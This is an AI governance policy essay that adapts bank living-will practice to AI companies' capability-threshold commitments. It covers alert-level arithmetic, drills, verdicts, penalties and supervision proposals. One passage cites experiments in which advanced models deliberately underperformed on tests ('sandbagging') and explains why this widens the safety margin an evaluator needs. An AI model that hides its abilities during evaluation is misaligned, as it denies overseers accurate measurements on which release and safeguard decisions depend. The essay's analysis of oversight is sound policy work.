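These objections apply more strongly to a numerical pass mark for dangerous abilities than to a power to reject frameworks with obvious gaps. An official does not need to know how to measure biological risk to see that a company has set no threshold, has not named who makes the final decision, or has promised to pause only at its own discretion. Stelling and colleagues' scores could help officials decide where to start such a review. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have met 75 percent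 of their criteria for governance, such as who decides and who audits, but only 39 percent of those for analysing risk. The researchers suggest governance may be further ahead because companies can borrow from older industries.

The leaders of the main AI companies now want some kind of outside gatekeeper, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Amodei proposed a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, that could block a release immediately. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body overseen by the government, starting with voluntary reviews that could later become compulsory. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. Critics fear that the largest companies would shape such rules to suit themselves, since they already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a complicated approval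 process and smaller competitors do not.

OpenAI's proposal for a federal law would also override the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that Congress could override them before the federal tests were ready, leaving a period in which neither system worked. During that period, state officials would lack even the power to punish a company for breaking its promises.

Axios reports that in the summer of 2026 the federal government twice restricted or delayed access to new models because of fears about cyberattacks, first with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials had begun to decide which models were too dangerous to release freely, without a published test that companies could prepare for or the public could examine.

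## Applying the living-will record to a capability-threshold commitment

A hypothetical AI company publishes this commitment: "If our model reaches level X, we will apply safeguards Y." Even if the company is sincere, it may fail to keep the commitment. It has not explained how it will measure X, how long Y will take to build, who will decide, or what happens if it does nothing. The first living wills had similar gaps, which bank regulators spent the next decade finding. Their findings can help fix each part of the commitment.

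In this example, X is the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company measures it with a test scored from 0 to 100 and considers a model dangerous at 80. Y is stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, plus filters that block dangerous requests.

### Stating the assumptions

In 2012 Bank of America wrote in its public plan that if it failed, a temporary bridge bank would emerge as a viable business "subject to certain assumptions", The Nation reported. Regulators later faulted the big banks for unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions, and in 2024 they found faults at four banks by changing the conditions in a test.

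The AI company should therefore list the assumptions its commitment depends on. For example, the company assumes that its testers can get the model's best performance, that users will not make the model much more capable after release, and that the filters will stop a determined attacker. It should then vary each assumption and report the point at which the commitment would fail.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch one way to do this in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They describe a hypothetical developer that allows for a year of improvement from better prompts and tools, and for some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to reassess its safety. An assumption with a limit like this is more useful than a general caveat because someone can notice when it stops being true.

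The company also has to justify the number 80. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the nonprofit SaferAI recommends that a company start with a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. One of its examples is a 10 percent chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The company then sets thresholds in pairs. If a measure of danger, such as the test score, reaches one threshold, a measure of the safeguards, such as the share of attacks they stop, must reach the other. If it doesn't, development stops until the safeguards improve.

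With paired thresholds, the company promises a result instead of an activity. For example, it could commit to filters that stop 99 percent of attacks by hired experts, whereas the original commitment required only that it have filters. But linking a test score to the chance of a catastrophe would still depend heavily on expert judgement. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance, as the US aviation regulator does when it allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No regulator has done this for AI, so the company would choose its own tolerance.

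### How early the alert must come

A failing bank has to file for bankruptcy while it still has the cash its plan requires, so in 2016 regulators asked for early triggers. The AI company likewise needs an alert at a score below 80, because if it waits for 80 before it starts building safeguards, it will have a dangerous model without them for months.

Suppose the model's score rises by 4 points a month, the safeguards take 3 months to put in place, the company tests every 2 months, and a result can be wrong by up to 3 points. In the worst case, the model passes the alert level just after a test. The company finds out 2 months later and needs another 3 months to act, by which time the score has risen 20 points. The first test may also have understated the score by 3 points:

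4 × (3 + 2) + 3 = 23 points

The alert therefore belongs at 80 − 23 = 57. To check this, suppose a test gives a result just under 57 when the true score is just under 60, so the company does nothing. At the next test the true score is almost 68, and the company starts work. Three months later the safeguards are ready and the true score is just under 80.

The table shows how the alert level moves when one of the estimates changes.

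| Change | Margin needed | Alert level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × (3 + 2) + 3 = 23 | 57 |
| The score rises by 8 points a month | 8 × (3 + 2) + 3 = 43 | 37 |
| The company tests every month | 4 × (3 + 1) + 3 = 19 | 61 |
| The safeguards take 1 month | 4 × (1 + 2) + 3 = 15 | 65 |

The pace could realistically double, since METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. If the pace doubled and the company kept its alert at 57, its model could become dangerous two and a half months before the safeguards were ready. Banks face the same problem when they underestimate how much cash a bankruptcy will require.

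An early alert also has a cost. If the tests are accurate and the company notices the alert one month late, which is the average delay, the safeguards will be ready at a score of 73, almost two months before they are needed. Filters sometimes block legitimate requests, so the company could lose customers for no benefit. It can reduce this cost by separating preparation from use. Once the safeguards are built, the company only has to allow for the time between tests and the measurement error:

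4 × 2 + 3 = 11 points

At a score of 57, the company would have to build the safeguards, and at 69 it would have to switch them on. Banks separate early triggers from late ones in the same way.

The arithmetic assumes steady progress, but scores can jump when a company trains a new model, so the company would need to test at set points during training as well as every two months. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes watching for "precursory capabilities", smaller abilities that a model must have before it can do the dangerous thing. A standards body would define them so that every company looked for the same warning signs. Tracking them would give a company some warning even if its main test was poor, provided that experts had identified the right precursors and a new model did not acquire all of them at once.

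### Preparing and rehearsing

Regulators told banks to prepare for a crisis by placing money in advance where it would be needed. They later called a binding promise to send the money an "imperfect substitute" for having it there already. The AI company should likewise name the person in charge of the safeguards, reserve staff and computing power, and hire outside testers before the score reaches 57. It also needs customer contracts that let it restrict the model at short notice, just as banks had to amend their derivatives contracts in advance.

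According to Campos and colleagues, a company can do most of the preparation before the final training run. It can work out how harm might occur, set its thresholds, and predict which safeguards the finished model will need. After that, it mainly has to measure the model and look for dangers it did not foresee. If preparing early cut the time needed for safeguards from 3 months to 1, the company could raise its alert from 57 to 65.

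Preparation may also make the company more honest. Zhang and colleagues cite the researcher Jonas Schuett, who argues that the high cost of pausing encourages superficial compliance. A company that has already built its safeguards loses less by admitting that it has reached the alert level. But some safeguards, such as protection against state-backed thieves, may be beyond any company's present ability. A company that needs one of these would have to pause, so it should hold enough cash, the nearest equivalent to a bank's capital, to survive a pause as long as its commitment implies.

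The company should then rehearse under conditions it did not choose, as the big banks had to in 2024. An AI examiner could announce without warning that a model had scored 57, then check whether the company could put its safeguards in place within the promised three months. Outside experts would try to defeat the safeguards. If they succeeded, the company would repeat the exercise with more time, which would show whether the safeguards failed because they were badly designed or because they were rushed.

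This drill would be more realistic than a bank's in one respect, because an AI company can have skilled people attack real filters on a real model. Regular attacks like these might have revealed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months, but they would not show whether executives would hold back a profitable product.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a proposal to adapt bank rules to AI, suggests exercises in which an employee tries to steal a model or several companies' models become more capable at once. The organisers would record how quickly people assessed the problem and adopted a fix. Mehta also proposes a way to count testing hours that takes account of the testers' independence and access. An hour with full access to a model's internals counts as 1, and an hour with ordinary public access counts as 0.2. For fully independent testers,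 this gives:

200 hours with public access × 0.2 = 40

50 hours with full access × 1 = 50

The shorter test counts for more. Mehta calls the weights placeholders, but the method deals with an easy evasion, in which a company promises many hours of outside testing and then gives the testers little to examine.

### Verdicts, penalties and amendments

An outside reviewer should judge the company's preparations using one of a few fixed verdicts, such as "adequate", "repair by a set date" or "inadequate". Bank regulators' formal findings have known consequences, but their 2026 warning to American Express had no formal status and left the company to guess what would follow. METR's criticism of Anthropic's Risk Reports also had no formal status.

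The reviewer also needs a deadline. Stan points out that signatories of the White House Accord must hire auditors by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment should cover what happens if a verdict is late. OpenAI's proposed federal law would let a company release its model anyway, but a safer rule would keep the safeguards on until the reviewer replies.

The main banking precedent for penalties is the limit on Wells Fargo's expansion, which was mild enough for regulators to use. The AI company's first penalty should therefore be one that an official could impose without destroying the company, such as a ban on releasing more capable models until it fixes the problems. If it had not fixed them after 60 days, it would have to stop training more capable models. The penalties should apply both to weak safeguards and to a failure to apply good ones. Neither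 the bank penalties nor the state AI laws cover both.

The last weakness is that the company can rewrite the commitment. A bank's managers can postpone a bankruptcy filing by lowering their estimate of the cash that bankruptcy would require. Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before it released the first model the standard applied to. Once a model scores 57, the company should still be able to tighten the rules for that model, but it should not be able to loosen them until the reviewer confirms that the safeguards work.

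An absolute ban would prevent the company from correcting mistakes. The company might discover that its model had memorised the test answers, making the score meaningless. The reviewer should be able to approve a correction and publish the reason. The company could also try to get around the ban by loosening its rules at a score of 56, so any weaker rule should take effect only after three months' public notice.

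The revised commitment might read:

> We test our models every two months. At a score of 57, we start building safeguards Y, for which we have already reserved staff, money and contracts. Once they are ready, we switch them on for any model that scores 69 or more. They must stop 99 percent of attacks by an outside reviewer, who also holds a surprise drill every year. The reviewer publishes one of three verdicts within 30 days, and the safeguards stay on until then. If the verdict is "inadequate", we release no stronger model until we have made the repairs, and if the repairs take more than 60 days, we also stop training any stronger model. We give three months' notice before weakening these rules, and once a model has scored 57, we cannot weaken them for that model without the reviewer's approval. We assume that scores rise by no more than 4 points a month. If they rise faster, we will lower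 both thresholds.

A company could adopt most of this by itself, but the penalties would be enforceable only if a law or contract gave someone else the power to impose them.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

Bank regulators have much more power over banks than anyone has over AI companies. A bank needs a licence to operate, and the government insures its deposits. No American law requires a licence to train an AI model. Supervisors also know the largest banks well. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest banking groups, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. By comparison, METR's investigation of Anthropic used the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks.

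Bank regulators can draw on more than a century of bank failures and can measure cash and losses in dollars. Mehta notes that an auditor has no comparable balance sheet for an AI model's capabilities, and that no market continually reprices the danger an AI company poses. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, adds that regulators' knowledge lags further behind companies' in AI than in finance, and that AI has more unidentified risks.

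A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a bank's cash balance is the same whoever counts it. Mehta cites experiments in which advanced models deliberately underperformed, known as "sandbagging". The 3-point allowance in the example covers ordinary measurement error, but a model that hid 15 points of its ability would require a much wider margin:

4 × (3 + 2) + 3 + 15 = 38 points

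The alert would have to drop by 15, from 57 to 42. In practice nobody would know that 15 was the right figure, so the company could not solve this problem with a wider margin alone.

The review schedule for bank living wills is far too slow for AI. The eight largest American banking groups had to file their latest plans by July 1, 2025, according to the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve and FDIC published their replies on May 22, 2026, more than ten months later. In ten months, the invented model's score would rise by 40 points. If the company submitted its plan when the model scored 57, the model would pass the danger level in less than six months, well before the regulator replied.

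Competition is also harder to control in AI than in banking. The regulators that restrict a large American bank also oversee most of its main rivals, but an AI company that holds back a model may lose customers to a foreign developer or to a model that anyone can download and run.

Some of the possible harms are also irreversible. A central bank can lend to stop a panic, and a government can compensate depositors. Mehta points out that nobody could provide an equivalent rescue if a dangerous AI system spread. A company cannot recall stolen model weights. Regulators penalized Wells Fargo eight months after rejecting its plan, and the delay did little harm because the bank was healthy. The same delay could be disastrous at a company whose model was already dangerous.

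Supervision does not always work in banking either. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, summarised in PwC's *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025), its staff spent more than 20,000 hours supervising Silicon Valley Bank in 2022, about a year's work for ten people, but did not step up their response in time. Much of the effort went into process and documentation. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026), by a former Federal Reserve governor, begins with the failures of 2023.

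*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts, despite formal compliance, in Japanese nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. An AI supervisor could fail in the same way if it mainly checked that the required documents existed.

### Proposals to supervise AI companies like banks

Several researchers nevertheless want to borrow from bank supervision. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a law that would forbid companies to train models above a certain size unless they accepted government supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, attend meetings and question staff. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case,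 revoke the company's licence.

Wills argues that this suits a field in which officials do not yet know which rules to write. Supervisors would learn about the technology before committing to detailed requirements, and they could see models that the public cannot use. A related proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would regulate large AI developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. Living wills similarly cover a whole banking group.

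The LessWrong essay describes how supervisors might work day to day. They would first assess whether the company managed its risks sensibly, then investigate particular problems, for example by trying to repeat a surprising safety test. Such close supervision is practical only when there are few firms, and according to the essay, three to six American companies are at the frontier. If each had a team as large as the Federal Reserve's teams in 2014, six companies would need 90 to 120 supervisors.

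The most serious objection is capture, in which supervisors come to serve the companies they oversee. They may hope for a much better-paid job there, or gradually adopt the views of people they meet every day. The essay concedes that close supervision makes this worse. Executives can also keep things from supervisors by discussing them in private, and supervisors with wide discretion may use it arbitrarily. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, accepts that supervisors sometimes have real power with little accountability, but argues that they often use it effectively. Gould's complaints about living wills give the banks' view of this power, since banks felt bound by guidance that was officially voluntary.

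Another group of proposals would have the industry regulate itself under government control. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) models its proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. Membership would be compulsory, and independent members would outnumber industry members on the board. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervising agency could impose its own. The body would handle lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and the agency would handle model suspensions and large fines.

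Thomas argues that such a body could pay AI engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress does not let government agencies do, and that the president could not dismiss its board. To deal with foreign rivals, cloud companies could offer foreign models only if they had passed the body's tests. Thomas admits that a determined individual would still find a way to use models that had not passed.

Critics doubt that the industry body would stay independent or do enough. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that such proposals give one body many jobs, from writing rules to judging disputes, that require different expertise and raise different constitutional problems. A second Cato article (2026) notes that Congress expanded the Securities and Exchange Commission's power over Wall Street's self-regulatory bodies in 1975, after experience had exposed gaps. Steele (2026), in *Financial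 Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, would give an industry body at most a narrow role alongside public oversight. The idea reached the White House as a draft executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August 2026 that the order had stalled.

Less ambitious proposals would each supply one part of the revised commitment. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to hold every major developer's published safety framework to minimum standards. This would create a power to reject weak frameworks, which the state laws do not provide. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator controlled by the White House.

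*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests a reward instead of a penalty. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that volunteered, and certification would protect those developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The proposal shares a weakness with the FDIC's proposed discount for banks that keep their data ready, because the least prepared companies can decline to take part. It also adds the risk that, if a certifier is too lenient, people harmed by a model will be unable to sue.

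Mehta would make the safeguards increase automatically with the danger. The proposed measure multiplies a model's training compute by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many people and systems it can reach. Companies would have a reason to understate these numbers, as banks have chosen favourable assumptions when calculating their own risks. Bank regulators responded by requiring that a bank's own figure for its risk-weighted assets be at least 72.5 percent of the figure from a standard method. Mehta would have AI companies publish both their own figure and a standard one. Mehta acknowledges that such numbers could give false assurance by looking more rigorous than they are, and wants to test them in pilots before anyone relies on them.

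### Safety cases as an alternative

In a safety case, a developer argues from evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in the energy, chemical and transport industries began writing safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when following fixed design rules no longer seemed sufficient. Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety framework covers a whole company, while a safety case covers one system, which is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

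Under its commitment, the invented company can release a model that scores 56 without further explanation. In a safety case, it would have to explain why 56 is safe, why the test is a good guide, and what would happen if users improved the model. It could also use new kinds of evidence without waiting for someone to rewrite the rules, which is valuable because tests in this field go out of date quickly.

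The flexibility also makes a safety case harder to check than a score. Critics have long argued that safety cases create false assurance, because a good one is very difficult to write or review. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. The banks' 2013 plans were similar arguments. Each firm explained at great length why it could fail safely, and the FDIC found none of the plans credible. METR similarly rejected Anthropic's February argument about automated research, though it agreed with the conclusion.

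A safety case works better alongside a trigger than in place of one. Pistillo recommends that companies commit to writing safety cases at set points in a model's development and use the results to revise their safeguards and frameworks. In the example, a score of 57 would require the company to build its safeguards and write a safety case for them. The company could choose which arguments to make in the safety case but could not delay writing it.

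### Which steps survive the differences

Advance preparation, drills and the ban on late amendments transfer best to AI because none of them requires a precise measure of danger. An outsider can check whether the reserved staff exist, whether an attacker can get past the filters, and whether the company has changed the text of its commitment. The company should still state its assumptions, but it would have to review them with every new model, whereas the largest banks file living wills every two years.

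The method for calculating the alert level still applies, though the result will rarely be as exact as 57. A company should use several tests and leave a wide margin. If it cannot estimate how fast a model is improving or tell whether the model is hiding its abilities, it should apply the safeguards immediately, much as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their biological safeguards in 2025.

Fixed verdicts would be useful only if they arrived within weeks, and that speed probably requires reviewers who already work inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology examined OpenAI's proposed law and found that trained reviewers and agreed tests are in short supply. The first verdicts may therefore have to focus on obvious gaps, such as a missing budget for the safeguards.

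Penalties are the hardest part to transfer. A company cannot impose them credibly on itself, and a law that binds only some developers may send customers to those it doesn't bind. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* warned in 2024 that private commitments could reduce the pressure for public rules by making companies look responsible. Because the worst harms may be irreversible, officials would have to penalise poor preparation before a model becomes dangerous. Bank regulators do this when they act against a healthy bank for an inadequate plan.

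The revised commitment still doesn't say what to do after a failure, which is the main subject of a living will. Mehta thinks the closest AI equivalent is a plan for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model, prepared in advance so that the company learns which of its systems depend on the model. The invented company would need to know who could shut the model down, which customers would lose a service they rely on, and whom to warn if the weights were stolen. It could rehearse this in a drill, but no shutdown plan would stop a thief from running a stolen copy.
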